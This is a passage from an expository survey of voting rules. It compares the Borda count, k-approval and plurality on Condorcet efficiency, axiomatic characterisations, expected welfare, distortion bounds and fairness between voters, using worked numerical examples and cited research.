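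That symmetry disappears when every division of the voters is equally likely. Electorates in which one option heads a large share of the ballots are then common, and 2-approval scores first and second place the same. The Borda count is also no longer the best rule. Cervone, Gehrlein and Zwicker (2005) proved in *Which Scoring Rule Maximizes Condorcet Efficiency?* that the best value for second place is about 0.372, which contradicted a 1992 result by Van Newenhizen. Van Newenhizen had compared the angles between planes that divide the space of possible electorates, and concluded that the widest angle encloses the largest volume. That would be true if the space were a ball, but it has corners, so a wider angle can enclose less volume.

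Cervone and colleagues also offer an intuition for why the best value is below 1/2, though their proof works by calculating volumes. Suppose the majority order is A, B, C. A scoring rule elects A by returning either that order or A, C, B. The Borda count is the most likely to return the first order and plurality the most likely to return the second, so a compromise between them plausibly elects A most often. The Borda count remains the best scoring rule for ordering any given pair of options as the majority does, and for reproducing the whole majority order when there is one. By symmetry, the scoring rule most likely to rank the Condorcet loser last gives second place about 0.628.

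The most efficient rule is about one and a half percentage points more efficient than the Borda count, but it elects a Condorcet loser with probability 0.0013. Wilson and Pritchard suggest that replacing the Borda count may not be worthwhile.

These results assume that nobody is indifferent. Gehrlein and Valognes also let voters tie two of the three options, which then share the points. In their calculations, every scoring rule becomes more efficient as more voters do so. If all voters tie exactly two options, the Borda count always agrees with the majority. Each ballot singles out either a favourite or a least-liked option, and whenever it puts one option above another, the gap is 3/4 of a point, so Borda totals are just head-to-head margins on another scale. Making voters break such ties at random lowers the efficiency of all the rules.

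*Borda efficiency of constant scoring rules with large electorates* (Gehrlein, 1981) measures how often k-approval picks the Borda winner among m options under impartial culture, for m greater than three. It does so most often when k is half of m, and equally often for k and m − k. With ten options, 5-approval therefore picks the Borda winner most often, and 1-approval and 9-approval pick it equally often.

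Edward Foley, a law professor, and Eric Maskin write in their primer for the *Democracy Reform Primer Series* that virtually all real-world elections have a Condorcet winner. They attribute this to voters mostly lining up from left to right. They recommend electing the Condorcet winner, whom the voter in the middle prefers, because doing so counteracts polarization.

### When a majority's first choice loses

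The strongest objection to the Borda count is that it can reject an option that more than half the voters rank first, even though such an option is always the Condorcet winner. In an example from Maskin's *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* (2025), 55% of voters rank Y, X, Z and 45% rank X, Z, Y. With 100 voters and scores of 3, 2 and 1 points, X gets 245, Y 210 and Z 145, so X wins although a majority ranks Y first. Under 2-approval, X also wins, because every voter ranks it in the top two.

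Plurality is the only scoring rule that always elects a majority's first choice. If second place scores more than last place, the first choice of a majority close enough to half can lose, as Y does. The Borda count always elects the first choice of a large enough majority. With m options, Y gains at least one point on X from each supporter and loses at most m − 1 points to X on each other ballot. Y is therefore sure to win if its supporters make up more than (m−1)/m of the voters, which is two-thirds with three options and 90% with ten. Under 2-approval, the first choice of any majority short of unanimity can lose, and even a unanimous first choice can tie.

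Supporters of majority rule consider this a defect. Voters preferred Y to X by 55 to 45, but Y lost because of where the 45% ranked Z, which was nobody's first choice. If they had ranked X, Y, Z instead, Y would have won by 255 to 245, although no voter would have changed their preference between X and Y.

Defenders of the Borda count argue that Z's position is evidence of how strongly voters feel. Barberà and Bossert (2025), in *A Characterization of Black's Voting Rule*, split the Borda gap between two options into the majority margin and the number of options that voters place between them. Y has a majority margin of 10 over X. Z lies between them on 45 ballots, all of which rank X above Y, so X gains 45 points from the second part and wins by 35. When two options are neighbours on every ballot, the second part is zero, and the Borda count and majority rule rank them the same way.

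Maskin gives a reason to count the second part. Suppose an observer knows only the rankings and has no reason in advance to expect one option to be better liked than another. Then the expected difference in utility between X and Y is larger for a voter who puts Z between them than for one who doesn't, because the gap between the best and worst of three options contains the gap between any two neighbours. This assumption fails when the observer knows that Z is a near-copy of X, which is the basis of Nehring's objection to the Borda count. Maskin also allows that strength of preference may have no place in political elections, but holds that it is central to welfare economics, where the options are policies. That makes Maskin's support for majority rule in public elections easier to reconcile with a paper in favour of the Borda count.

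Eyal Baharad and Shmuel Nitzan instead see a problem in majority rule itself. They call a rule majority-decisive if a majority that agrees on its first choice can always impose it. In a 2002 passage quoted in Nitzan and Nitzan's *Balancing Democracy*, they argue that this leaves a large group of losers who may feel deeply alienated from the political system. They consider this problem milder than the tyranny of a permanent majority, since the winning group can change from one vote to the next. Scoring rules that give points for lower places reduce the problem.

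Nitzan and Nitzan (2024) then tried to weigh the two principles against each other by measuring what each one ignores when they order a pair of options differently. Majority rule ignores the Borda leader's margin, which they measure as a share of that leader's Borda score. The Borda count ignores the majority's margin, which they measure as a share of the votes on the majority side. In the 17-voter profile, C leads A by 20 Borda points to 18, so majority rule ignores 2/20, or 10%. A leads C by 9 votes to 8, so the Borda count ignores 1/9, or 11%.

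In the simulated electorates, majority rule had the lower expected cost, and in a separate comparison plurality did better than majority rule. One weakness of the measure is that adding a point to every place cuts majority rule's cost to about 5% without changing the Borda result. In the comparison with plurality, only first places count as strength of feeling, so the result offers little reassurance to anyone who cares about the rest of the ranking.

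Saari defends the Borda count by asking which groups of ballots ought to cancel out. If three voters rank the options A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, each option has one first, one second and one third place, so the three ballots together seem to favour none of them. Adding two such groups to the 17-voter profile gives each option six more Borda points, and C still wins with 26 points to 24 for A and 19 for B. But the six new voters prefer C to A by 4 to 2, which turns A's lead of 9 to 8 over C into a defeat by 11 to 12. C also beats B, so the Condorcet winner changes from A to C.

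Every scoring rule gives the options in such cycles equal scores. Two voters with opposite rankings of three options also balance each other, but k-approval does not treat them as a tie. 2-approval favours the middle option, and plurality favours the two at the ends. Head-to-head contests produce a tie for opposite rankings but not for cycles. Only the Borda count treats both groups as ties, which Saari considers a reason to trust it where it departs from the majority.

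A supporter of majority rule need not accept the premise, because four of the six newcomers prefer C to A, and that can count as a reason to elect C. Risse (2005), in *Why the count de Borda cannot beat the Marquis de Condorcet*, argues that Saari gives defenders of majority rule no reason to change their minds, but also holds that majority rule is a sound method and never the only reasonable one. This seems right about the cancellation argument, because the two sides disagree about whether a cycle is a tie or a set of real majorities.

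In 1958 the economist Duncan Black proposed, as a compromise, electing the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise using the Borda count. Young and Levenglick called this rule "somewhat ad hoc", and Barberà and Bossert have now given what they believe is its first derivation from axioms.

### Axioms that single out the Borda count

Another way to choose between rules is to list the properties a good rule should have and find which rules satisfy them all. Peyton Young did this for the Borda count in 1974. His central property is consistency, which requires that if two separate groups of voters would each elect X, the combined group also elects X. Young later showed that the scoring rules are exactly those that satisfy consistency, equal treatment of voters and of options, and a technical continuity condition. Scoring rules add up points, so they include k-approval for every k.

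Two further conditions rule out every remaining method except the Borda count. Faithfulness requires that when there is only one voter, that voter's first choice is the sole winner. Cancellation requires that all options tie when every head-to-head contest is a tie. Plurality is faithful but fails cancellation, as the two opposite rankings show. For k of 2 or more, k-approval also fails cancellation, and it fails faithfulness because a lone voter's top k options all tie.

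Consistency also separates scoring rules from majority rule. In Saari's example, A is the Condorcet winner among the 17 voters. The six newcomers' rankings are balanced, so a rule that treats voters and options equally must declare a three-way tie when applied to the newcomers alone. Consistency then requires A to win among all 23 voters, but the Condorcet winner is now C. Therefore, no rule that treats voters and options equally can be consistent and always elect the Condorcet winner. *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates* shows that the conflict can arise with as few as five voters.

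Maskin starts from modified independence, a weaker form of Arrow's condition that lets the ranking of two options depend on the options voters place between them. The other conditions are mild. For example, the rule must treat voters equally, treat options equally, and work for every profile. Positive responsiveness requires that a tie between X and Y break in X's favour if some voters move X above Y. Ranking consistency requires that if several groups of voters produce the same complete order, its top option also win when the groups combine. Maskin proved that the Borda count is the only continuous method of ordering the options that meets all these conditions.

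A special case shows how the proof works. Suppose every voter has one of the rankings X, Y, Z; Z, X, Y; or Y, Z, X. If each ranking has a third of the voters, X and Y must tie by symmetry. Moving voters between the first two rankings can't change how X and Y compare, because X is directly above Y in both. So X and Y tie whenever these two rankings together have two-thirds of the voters. By positive responsiveness, X is ahead if their combined share is larger and behind if it is smaller, which is the Borda order. Majority rule would put the dividing line at one half, but the Borda count gives double weight to voters with the ranking Y, Z, X, because Z is between Y and X.

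Maskin's argument against plurality uses the 2016 Republican primaries. Suppose 40% of voters rank Trump, Kasich, Rubio; 25% rank Rubio, Kasich, Trump; and 35% rank Kasich, Trump, Rubio. Plurality puts Trump first. If the 25% switch to Kasich, Trump, Rubio, Kasich wins with 60%. Every voter still has the same preference between Trump and Kasich, and nobody ranks Rubio between them before or after the switch, so the order of the two should not have changed. 2-approval fails the same test, with Kasich ahead of Trump by 100% to 75% before the switch and tied with him at 100% afterwards.

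| Condition | Borda count | Plurality | k-approval with k of 2 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency (Young) | yes | yes | yes |
| Faithfulness (Young) | yes | yes | no |
| Cancellation (Young) | yes | no | no |
| Modified independence (Maskin) | yes | no | no |
| Positive responsiveness (Maskin) | yes | yes | no |
| Ranking consistency (Maskin) | yes | yes | yes |

2-approval fails positive responsiveness. If X and Y are tied and one voter changes their ranking from Y, X, Z to X, Y, Z, both candidates still get a point from that voter, so the tie remains.

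Ranking consistency is a mild condition, but for three options the theorem needs it. Gendler (2024), in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, studies rules other than the Borda count that satisfy the modified independence condition, and Maskin describes one of Gendler's rules that meets every condition except ranking consistency. For more than three options, *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda* (2024) proves that conditions of this kind make the order of any two options depend only on their Borda scores. Maskin's proof also assumes a continuum of voters. Barokas and Nitzan (2025), in *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies*, extend the result to finite electorates by requiring that a small change in voters' preferences not affect the outcome too strongly.

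## Welfare when points stand for utility

The conditions that single out the Borda count concern only rankings, but people who choose a voting rule often care about how much the winner benefits the voters. The usual measure of this is utilitarian welfare, the sum of all voters' utilities for an option, where a voter's utility is a number for how much that voter would benefit from the option. By this measure, the best option is the one with the highest total.

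Ballots don't contain utilities, so the points for each place serve as imputed utilities. Borda welfare is the total in Borda points, and k-approval welfare is the total in k-approval points.

### Each rule is best by its own points

When a scoring rule's own points measure welfare, its winner always has the highest total welfare, so comparing rules this way is circular. In the 17-voter profile, plurality would favor A, 2-approval would favor B and the Borda count would favor C.

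Avoiding this circular reasoning requires independent information about utility. Suppose each of the 17 voters gets 10 units of benefit from a first choice and none from a last choice. If a second choice is worth 1 unit, the totals are 90 for A, 84 for C and 13 for B. If it is worth 5, C leads with 100. If it is worth 9, B leads C by 117 to 116. All three cases fit the same ballots, but the best option is different in each.

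### The points that maximize expected utility

One way to supply the missing information is to treat utilities as random. In *On the Justice of Decision Rules*, Apesteguia, Ballester and Ferrer (2011) assume that each voter's utility for each option is drawn independently from the same distribution, and that voters rank the options honestly. They prove that, for any such distribution with a density and a finite mean, a single scoring rule has the highest expected welfare on every profile among all rules that use only rankings.

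A voter's utility for the option they rank first is the highest of m random draws, their utility for the option they rank second is the second highest, and so on. Because the draws are independent, other voters' ballots add no information about this voter's utilities. An option's expected welfare is therefore the sum, over all ballots, of the expected utility of the place each ballot gives it. Using those expected utilities as the points for each place elects the option with the highest expected welfare.

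With three options, only the worth of second place matters. Write E₁, E₂ and E₃ for the expected utilities of first, second and third place. Rescaling so that first place gets 1 and last place 0 gives

w = (E₂ − E₃) / (E₁ − E₃)

If utilities are uniform between 0 and 1, the three draws divide the interval into four pieces of equal expected length. The expected utilities are 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4, so w is 1/2 and the Borda count is best. The same argument works for any number of options, since m draws divide the interval into m + 1 pieces of equal expected length, and the expected utilities therefore fall in equal steps.

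The answer changes if utilities follow an exponential distribution, where low values are common and high ones rare. With a mean of 1, the lowest of three draws averages 1/3, the middle one averages 1/2 more than the lowest, and the highest averages 1 more than the middle one. If last place is worth 0 and first place 1, second place is then worth (1/2)/(3/2) = 1/3. If high utilities are more common, with density 2u between 0 and 1, the expected utilities from first to last place are 30/35, 24/35 and 16/35, and second place is worth 8/14 = 4/7.

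| Distribution of utilities | First | Second | Third | Worth of second place | Best option for the 17 voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density 2/u³ above 1 | 3.20 | 1.60 | 1.20 | 1/5 | A |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 1.83 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 1/3 | C |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1/2 | C |
| Density 2u from 0 to 1 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 4/7 | C |

The first row is an extreme case in which a few options are worth far more to a voter than the rest. In this case, w falls below 1/4, where A overtakes C.

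Apesteguia and colleagues prove that the direction of these shifts is general. If the density falls as utility rises, the drops in points between ranks get smaller going down the ranking, which moves the rule towards plurality. If the density rises, the drops get larger, which moves the rule towards veto. Good options are then so close together that their order matters little, while bad options can differ a lot. When utilities bunch in the middle, as in a normal distribution, the largest drops are at the two ends. With five normally distributed utilities, the drops are about 0.67, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.67 standard deviations.

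### Polarized utilities and k-approval

Polarized utilities have the opposite effect. If voters find each option either very good or very bad, the group an option belongs to matters far more than its rank within that group.

In an extreme case, a voter values each option at almost exactly 1 with probability p and otherwise at almost exactly 0. The option in place k is worth almost 1 only if the voter likes at least k options, so its expected utility is the probability of liking at least k. The drop in points from place k to place k+1 is then the probability of liking exactly k.

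With three options, second place is worth p. So if voters like 95% of options, w is 0.95 and B, the Condorcet loser, is the best choice for the 17 voters. With ten options and p = 1/2, about 66% of the fall in points from first place to last comes between places 4 and 7. Under the Borda count a third of the fall comes there, and under 5-approval all of it comes between places 5 and 6. With 100 options and the same p, about 96% of the fall comes between places 40 and 61, so the best points are close to 50-approval.

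k-approval is exactly optimal if every voter likes exactly k options. This case breaks the assumption of independent draws, because a voter who likes k options can't like another. It fits a more general theorem by Boutilier, Caragiannis and colleagues, in *Optimal Social Choice Functions*. They let a voter's utilities for different options depend on each other, and require only that the distribution treat all options alike and that voters be independent draws from it. The best rule is still a scoring rule whose points are the expected utilities of the places. If each voter values k options, chosen at random, at 1 and the others at 0, those points are 1 for the first k places and 0 below.

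The choice between the two rules therefore depends on how voters value the options. Borda's equal steps suit voters who value the options at evenly spaced levels from worst to best. The single cutoff in k-approval suits voters who sort options into acceptable and unacceptable, provided that most of them accept the same number of options.

### Laplace's electors and Weber's measure

Laplace used the same idea to support the Borda count two centuries earlier. In *The Analytic Theory of Probabilities*, he imagined an elector who can assign each candidate any degree of merit from zero to a maximum a. Knowing only the elector's ranking, he averaged over all the assignments of merit that fit it. With i candidates, the one in place r has an average merit of a(i − r + 1)/(i + 1). These averages fall in equal steps, so he concluded that ballots should be scored with Borda points.

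Laplace also treated a tribunal that must decide which of several causes produced an event. A judge who ranks the causes by probability has to give them probabilities that add up to 1. Averaging over all the assignments that fit the ranking now gives the cause in place r

(1/i) × (1/i + 1/(i−1) + ... + 1/r)

With three causes, the averages are 11/18, 5/18 and 2/18, so second place is worth 1/3, as with exponential utilities. The two cases differ only in that the judges' numbers have a fixed sum. The assumption that every voter has the same total utility is therefore substantive, and it is enough to replace the Borda count with a rule closer to plurality.

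Weber (1978), in *Comparison of Public Choice Systems*, asked how much welfare each rule achieves when utilities are uniform and independent. Weber's measure, effectiveness, compares a rule with two benchmarks. A rule has an effectiveness of 0% if it does no better than picking an option at random, and 100% if it always picks the option with the highest true welfare. For very large electorates, the Borda count has an effectiveness of √(m/(m+1)). k-approval has

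√(3mk(m−k)/(m−1)) / (m+1)

according to formulas that the GitHub user endolith transcribed in *Some quotes from Weber (1978)*. This expression is the same for k and m − k, so plurality and veto are equally effective, and it is highest when k is half of m.

| Number of options | Plurality or veto | k-approval, k as near as possible to m/2 | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75.0% | 75.0% | 86.6% |
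| 4 | 69.3% | 80.0% | 89.4% |
| 6 | 60.6% | 81.3% | 92.6% |
| 10 | 49.8% | 83.0% | 95.3% |
| Very many | 0% | 86.6% | 100% |

With ten options, 3-approval has an effectiveness of 76%. If k stays at 3 while the number of options grows, effectiveness falls towards zero, but if k stays at 30% of the options, it approaches 79%. No other rule based on rankings does better than the Borda count in this model, so its shortfall with three options comes from using rankings at all.

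These percentages are shares of the possible gain over a random choice, which can be small. With ten voters and three options, the expected total utility is 5 for a random choice, 5.60 for plurality and 5.67 for the Borda count.

Even with the same utilities, the best rule can also depend on how success is measured. Apesteguia, Ballester and Ferrer (2006), in *On the Justice of Voting Systems*, counted how often a rule picks the option with the highest total utility, regardless of how much utility is lost when it doesn't. With two voters, three options and uniform utilities, the Borda count picks that option about 74% of the time, plurality 64% and veto 65%. Rules that give second place more than 0 but less than 1/2 a point do slightly better than the Borda count.

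The difference comes from pairs of voters with opposite rankings, such as A, B, C and C, B, A. All three options then have an expected total of 1, so they tie under the Borda count. But B's total is more closely correlated with each rival's total than the rivals' totals are with each other. B's total is therefore the middle one more often than A's or C's, and it is the highest in 30% of such cases, compared with 35% each for A and C.

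### The worst-off and the best-off voter

Apesteguia and colleagues also replace the sum of utilities with two other standards. Maximin judges an option by the utility of the voter who likes it least, and maximax by the utility of the voter who likes it most. The best rules under these standards are generally not scoring rules, so the 2011 paper approximates them.

For maximin, the approximation replaces the distribution of utility at each place with an exponential distribution that has the same mean. The expected lowest of several independent exponential utilities is 1 divided by the sum of the reciprocals of their means. Choosing the option with the smallest sum of reciprocals is therefore best, and this is a scoring rule. For three options with uniform utilities, the reciprocals are 4/3 for first place, 2 for second and 4 for third. Falling from second to third raises the sum three times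 as much as falling from first to second, so second place is worth 3/4 if first is worth 1 and third is worth 0. The mirror-image calculation for maximax gives 1/4. For every distribution, the maximin points are closer to veto than the utilitarian points are, and the maximax points are closer to plurality.

The approximation is rough. On the 17-voter profile, a worth of 3/4 elects C, but the paper's exact formula with uniform utilities gives B the highest expected minimum, 0.061 against 0.058 for C and 0.040 for A. With this many voters, the unhappiest one has almost always ranked the option last, so last places matter more than they do in the approximation. B has the fewest last places, which is why veto elects it too.

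### Where the premises fail

The theorems assume, among other things, that utilities are on a common scale, so that one voter's 0.7 means the same as another's. Real electorates can violate these assumptions. Boutilier and colleagues point out that the standard theory of utility, which infers strength of preference from choices between gambles, offers little basis for comparing utilities between people. They also note that many voting rules have nothing to do with maximizing a sum of utilities. They think the assumptions hold at least approximately in some settings, such as group recommendations and product design.

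A second premise is that one distribution describes every voter's utilities. If the nine voters who rank A first cared twice as much about the outcome as the other eight, the totals would be 18 for A, 8 + 8w for C and 18w for B. A would then be best for every w below 1, but the ballots would look the same, so no rule that treats voters equally could take the difference into account.

The requirement that the distribution treat all options alike is also demanding. It implies impartial culture, which Boutilier and colleagues themselves call unrealistic. It also excludes cases where we know that some options are near-copies of others, so Nehring's objection to the Borda count applies here too.

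Boutilier and colleagues therefore also propose learning the points from data. From a sample of voters with known utilities, a computer can search for the score vector that would have produced the most welfare. This works for any distribution of utilities if there is enough data. Finding the best k takes less data than finding a full score vector because k-approval is less flexible. For a given accuracy, the number of sampled profiles needed grows with the logarithm of the number of options for k-approval, and at least in proportion to the number of options for a full score vector.

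They tried the method on joke ratings from Jester, an online joke recommender. They took the eight most-rated jokes and the 50,699 people who had rated all of them, treated the ratings as utilities, and learned points from 100 groups of 100 people. The points for first through eighth place were 0.25, 0.15, 0.14, 0.13, 0.12, 0.11, 0.10 and 0. The drops at the two ends are ten times as large as any drop in between, which is the pattern for utilities that bunch in the middle.

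On 406 new groups, the best joke's total rating exceeded the winner's by an average of less than 0.9% under the learned points, the Borda count and a rule with points 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and by 1.13% under 3-approval. In the worst cases, the excess was about 10% under the first three rules and 15% under 3-approval. The Borda count did slightly better than the learned points, which had fitted some quirks of the training groups, even though its equal steps looked quite unlike the learned ones. All the differences are small, and the test is weaker evidence about k-approval in general because 3 was the only k tried.

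### The worst case

Worst-case analysis needs no probability distribution over utilities. Given a profile, it considers every set of utilities that fits the rankings and finds the largest possible ratio of the best option's total utility to the winner's. This ratio is called the distortion. A distortion of 1 means that the winner is certain to be best, and a distortion of 10 means that it might provide only a tenth of the best option's total utility. Models that use distances, such as that of Cheng and colleagues, invert the ratio because a lower total is better.

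Utilities need some limit, because a voter who ranks a losing option first might otherwise value it a million times more than anyone values anything else. Procaccia and Rosenschein, who introduced distortion, assumed that utilities are Borda points. Boutilier and colleagues call that assumption "extremely restrictive". It also brings back the circularity, since the Borda count then always has a distortion of 1. The more common assumption is that each voter's utilities add up to 1.

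Even then, a rule that always names a single winner can do badly. Suppose half the voters rank A first, the other half rank B first, and the rule elects A. The B voters may put their whole unit of utility on B, while the A voters value all m options equally at 1/m. B's total utility is then m + 1 times A's.

With m options, the total utility of plurality's winner is always within a factor of order m² of the best option's total. The winner comes first on at least 1/m of the ballots, and each of those voters values it at 1/m or more, so with n voters its total is at least n/m². No option can have a total above n. With fewer voters than options, this factor falls to order nm. According to *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025), no rule without a random element can improve on plurality by more than a constant factor.

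The Borda count has no such guarantee, and a case with two voters and four options shows why.

| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First | A | B |
| Second | X | X |
| Third | C | C |
| Fourth | B | A |

X wins the Borda count with 4 points, against 3 each for A and B and 2 for C. But suppose each voter gets one unit of utility from their first choice and none from the other options. Then A and B have a total utility of 1 each, and X, everyone's second choice, has 0. The distortion is infinite, and it stays infinite however many times the two voters are copied. 2-approval also elects X, with 2 points to 1 each for A and B. For any k of 2 or more, an option that everyone ranks second gets the highest possible k-approval score, so k-approval also has unbounded distortion. Plurality can't elect X, because no voter ranks X first.

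The gap between the points for first and second place is what protects against this case. *Distortion Under Public-Spirited Voting* (2023) extends the analysis to voters who rank options partly by their own utility and partly by everyone's average, with a weight γ on the average. With points rescaled to run from 1 for first place to 0 for last, and with a gap Δ between the first two places, a scoring rule's distortion is at least

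1 + (1 − γ)/(γΔ)

With ten options and voters who give equal weight to their own utility and the average utility, this lower limit is 2 for plurality and 10 for the Borda count. For k-approval with k of 2 or more, Δ is zero and the limit is infinite unless voters rank options entirely by average utility (γ = 1).

Drawing the winner by lot can also limit distortion. If a voter's utilities add up to 1, the option in place k has a utility of at most 1/k, because the options above it are worth at least as much. An option's total under Nauru's points of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on is therefore an upper limit on its welfare. Boutilier and colleagues propose a rule that uses a coin flip to decide between drawing an option with equal chances and drawing one with probability proportional to these points. With m options, its distortion is at most 2√(m(ln m + 1)). That is about 47 for 100 options, where plurality's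 guarantee is of order 10,000. The best possible randomized rule has a distortion of order √m.

The verdict on the Borda count changes if voters rank the options by distance. With m options, at least 1/m of the voters prefer the winner to any given rival under both plurality and the Borda count. For plurality, these are the voters who rank the winner first. Under the Borda count, each voter who prefers the rival gives it a lead of at least one point, and each voter who prefers the winner gives the winner a lead of at most m − 1 points. The winner's total must at least match the rival's, so at least 1/m of the voters must prefer the winner.

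Anyone nearer to the winner than to the rival must be at least half the gap between the two options from the rival. The rival's total distance is therefore at least n/(2m) times that gap, and the winner's total can exceed it by at most one gap for each of the other voters. The distortion is therefore at most 2m − 1, which is 19 with ten options. *Metric distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2024) confirms that Borda and plurality have the same distortion, and describes this as surprising because plurality discards most of each ranking.

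k-approval has no such limit, even with three options on a line. Put A at 0, X at 1 and B at 2, with 99 voters at A and one at B. Everyone ranks X second, so 2-approval elects it with 100 points to 99 for A. The total distance to X is 100, and the total distance to A is 2. With more voters at A, the ratio of 50 grows without end. The Borda count and plurality both elect A.

A similar difference appears when options are judged only by how many voters find them acceptable. *Approval-Based Elections and Distortion of Voting Rules* (2019) measures the worst possible gap between the share of voters who accept the most widely accepted option and the share who accept the winner. The gap can reach (m−1)/m under plurality and the Borda count, and 1 under k-approval and veto.

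The case against the Borda count assumes that voters get no utility from X yet all rank it second. If voters cared equally little about X, C and their last choice, one would expect them to order the three more or less at random. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Alipour and Goyal, 2026) models this randomness. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and voters are more likely to misorder two options the closer the options are in utility. A parameter β sets how precisely voters rank. At β = 5, a voter orders two options worth 1 and 0 correctly 99.3% of the time, and puts two equally good options in each order half the time.

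In the four-option example, with many voters of each type, X would then take second place on only about a third of the ballots. Its average Borda score would be close to 1 and A's close to 2, so X would lose. It would also lose under 2-approval.

Alipour and Goyal prove that in a large electorate the Borda count's distortion is at most β(1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)), however many options there are. At β = 5 the bound is about 5.1. Plurality's worst case with 100 options is at least about 49, because similar good options still split first places. This reverses the order that exact rankings give the two rules. Alipour and Goyal see this as support for the Borda-style methods that developers use to train language models on people's comparisons. They don't give a bound for k-approval with k of 2 or more.

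The Borda count's guarantee weakens as voters become more precise and disappears without noise. Noise also helps the Borda count when welfare is measured by voters' distances from the options. *Metric Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* finds that with enough noise, the Borda count's distortion stays below a fixed limit as the number of options grows. With less noise, the distortion grows, but more slowly than in proportion to the number of options.

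## Fairness between voters and groups

Two results can have the same total welfare but distribute it very differently among voters. A result might be fair if it leaves voters about equally satisfied with the winner, avoids a winner many voters strongly dislike, or gives each group of voters a share of the seats or money in proportion to its size. The Borda count and k-approval pass some of these tests and fail others.

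### Equal satisfaction with the winner

Darmann, Eckert and Klamler (2024), in *A Comparison of Social Welfare Functions Using the Gini Coefficient*, measure a voter's satisfaction by where the voter ranks the winner, which is equivalent to using Borda points. They compare voters using the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality that is 0 if all voters are equally satisfied and close to 1 if one voter has all the satisfaction. It equals the sum of the differences in points between every pair of voters, divided by the number of voters times the total points.

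In the 17-voter profile, electing A gives nine voters 2 points and eight voters none. That makes 72 pairs of voters who differ by 2 points, so the Gini coefficient is 144/(17 × 18), or 0.47. It is 0.39 for C and 0.24 for B. Electing the 2-approval winner B therefore spreads satisfaction most evenly, followed by the Borda winner C and then the plurality winner A.

Klamler, in *Borda vs. Plurality Rule*, reports that with three options the Borda count always does at least as well as plurality on this measure. A short calculation shows why. Let f be the share of voters who rank the winner first and μ the winner's average Borda points. With three options, the Gini coefficient is

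1 − μ + 2f − 2f²/μ

Because f is never more than half of μ, this expression increases with f and decreases with μ. The plurality winner has the highest f and the Borda winner has the highest μ, so the Borda winner's Gini coefficient can't be higher than the plurality winner's.

With four or more options, f and μ no longer settle the matter, and plurality can produce the more equal result. Nine voters are enough:

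| | 3 voters | 2 voters | 2 voters | 2 voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | B | C | D |
| Second | B | D | B | C |
| Third | C | A | A | A |
| Fourth | D | C | D | B |

Plurality elects A with three votes to two for each of the others. The Borda count elects B with 16 points to 15 for A, 13 for C and 10 for D. Electing A gives three voters 3 points and six voters 1 point, for a Gini coefficient of 36/(9 × 15), or 0.27. Electing B gives two voters 3 points, five voters 2 points and two voters none, for a coefficient of 42/(9 × 16), or 0.29. The Borda count elects the candidate with the most points in total, however unevenly those points are spread among voters. Under 3-approval, A also wins, because no voter ranks A last.

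With exactly three voters, the Borda winner again gives a more equal result than the plurality winner, as long as plurality doesn't end in a tie. If it does, the comparison is less predictable, especially with eight or more options.

An option can have a low Gini coefficient and still be a bad outcome. For example, an option that every voter ranks third out of four has a coefficient of 0. In the 17-voter profile, the most equal choice is B, which has the fewest Borda points and is the Condorcet loser. Someone who cares mainly about the least satisfied voter would use the maximin standard, which favors a scoring rule closer to veto than Borda is.

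### Polarizing and broadly accepted options

In an example by Saari, 15 people choose a drink. Six rank milk, wine, beer; five rank beer, wine, milk; and four rank wine, beer, milk. Milk wins under plurality, though nine of the 15 rank it last. Nobody ranks wine last, and it wins under the Borda count with 19 points to 14 for beer and 12 for milk. Wine also wins under 2-approval.

Barbaro (2025), in *Election methods and political polarization*, studies such cases in a model with three candidates and three groups of voters, each with its own ranking. One large group ranks candidate A first, another ranks A last, and neither is a majority. A smaller group of moderates can have any ranking that neither large group has. A candidate is polarizing if one large group ranks them first and the other ranks them last. There are eight possible profiles, if those that differ only by swapping the names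 of the two candidates other than A count as one.

Whenever the Borda count elects a polarizing candidate in this model, plurality does too, and so does the Condorcet method if there is a Condorcet winner. The reverse does not always hold. More generally, if a scoring rule elects a non-polarizing candidate, so does every scoring rule that gives second place more points. 2-approval elects a non-polarizing candidate in all eight profiles.

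The 17-voter profile fits this model, and the four voters who rank A, C, B are the moderates. A and C are both polarizing, because five voters rank A first and C last, and eight rank C first and A last. 2-approval elects B, the only non-polarizing candidate, while plurality and the Borda count do not. Polarizing candidates get few second places, so they gain the least when second place is worth more.

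A rule that resists polarizing candidates can overrule a majority. In Maskin's example of 55 voters against 45, the Borda count and 2-approval both reject a candidate whom the 55 rank first and the 45 rank last. Both rules do well by Barbaro's standard, but a supporter of majority rule would say they fail. Barbaro doesn't recommend veto and leaves strategic voting out of the model.

Barbaro also shows how plurality can make it pay for a candidate to become polarizing.

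| Share of voters | Ranking before | Ranking after |
|---|---|---|
| 34% | a, d, c, b | d, a, c, b |
| 33.5% | b, d, c, a | b, c, a, d |
| 32.5% | c, d, b, a | c, b, a, d |

At first, everyone ranks d second, and a wins under plurality with 34%. Then d takes a position that appeals to the first group and repels the other two, and wins under plurality even though 66% of voters now rank it last. Under the Borda count, the same move drops d from first place, with 200 points per 100 voters, to last place, with 102. Under 2-approval, d also wins before the move and loses after it.

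The same example supports the opposite complaint, that the Borda count can elect an option no voter ranks first, as it does with d before the move. k-approval is even more open to this complaint when k is 2 or more, because it gives first and second choices the same score.

Hoerner, Mayer and Napel (2024) ask which rule serves an individual voter best when all voters have equal weight. Plurality gives a voter the best chance of getting their top choice, so a voter who cares only about that should prefer plurality. The Borda count gives the best average rank for the outcome, so it should suit a voter who minds each step down their ranking equally.

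When voters have unequal weights, these results hold for the voters taken together but not for each voter individually. Hoerner, Mayer and Napel (2025) give an example with three shareholders choosing a chief executive from five candidates.

| | 45% of votes | 35% of votes | 20% of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | a | b | c |
| Second | d | c | e |
| Third | e | d | d |
| Fourth | c | e | b |
| Fifth | b | a | a |

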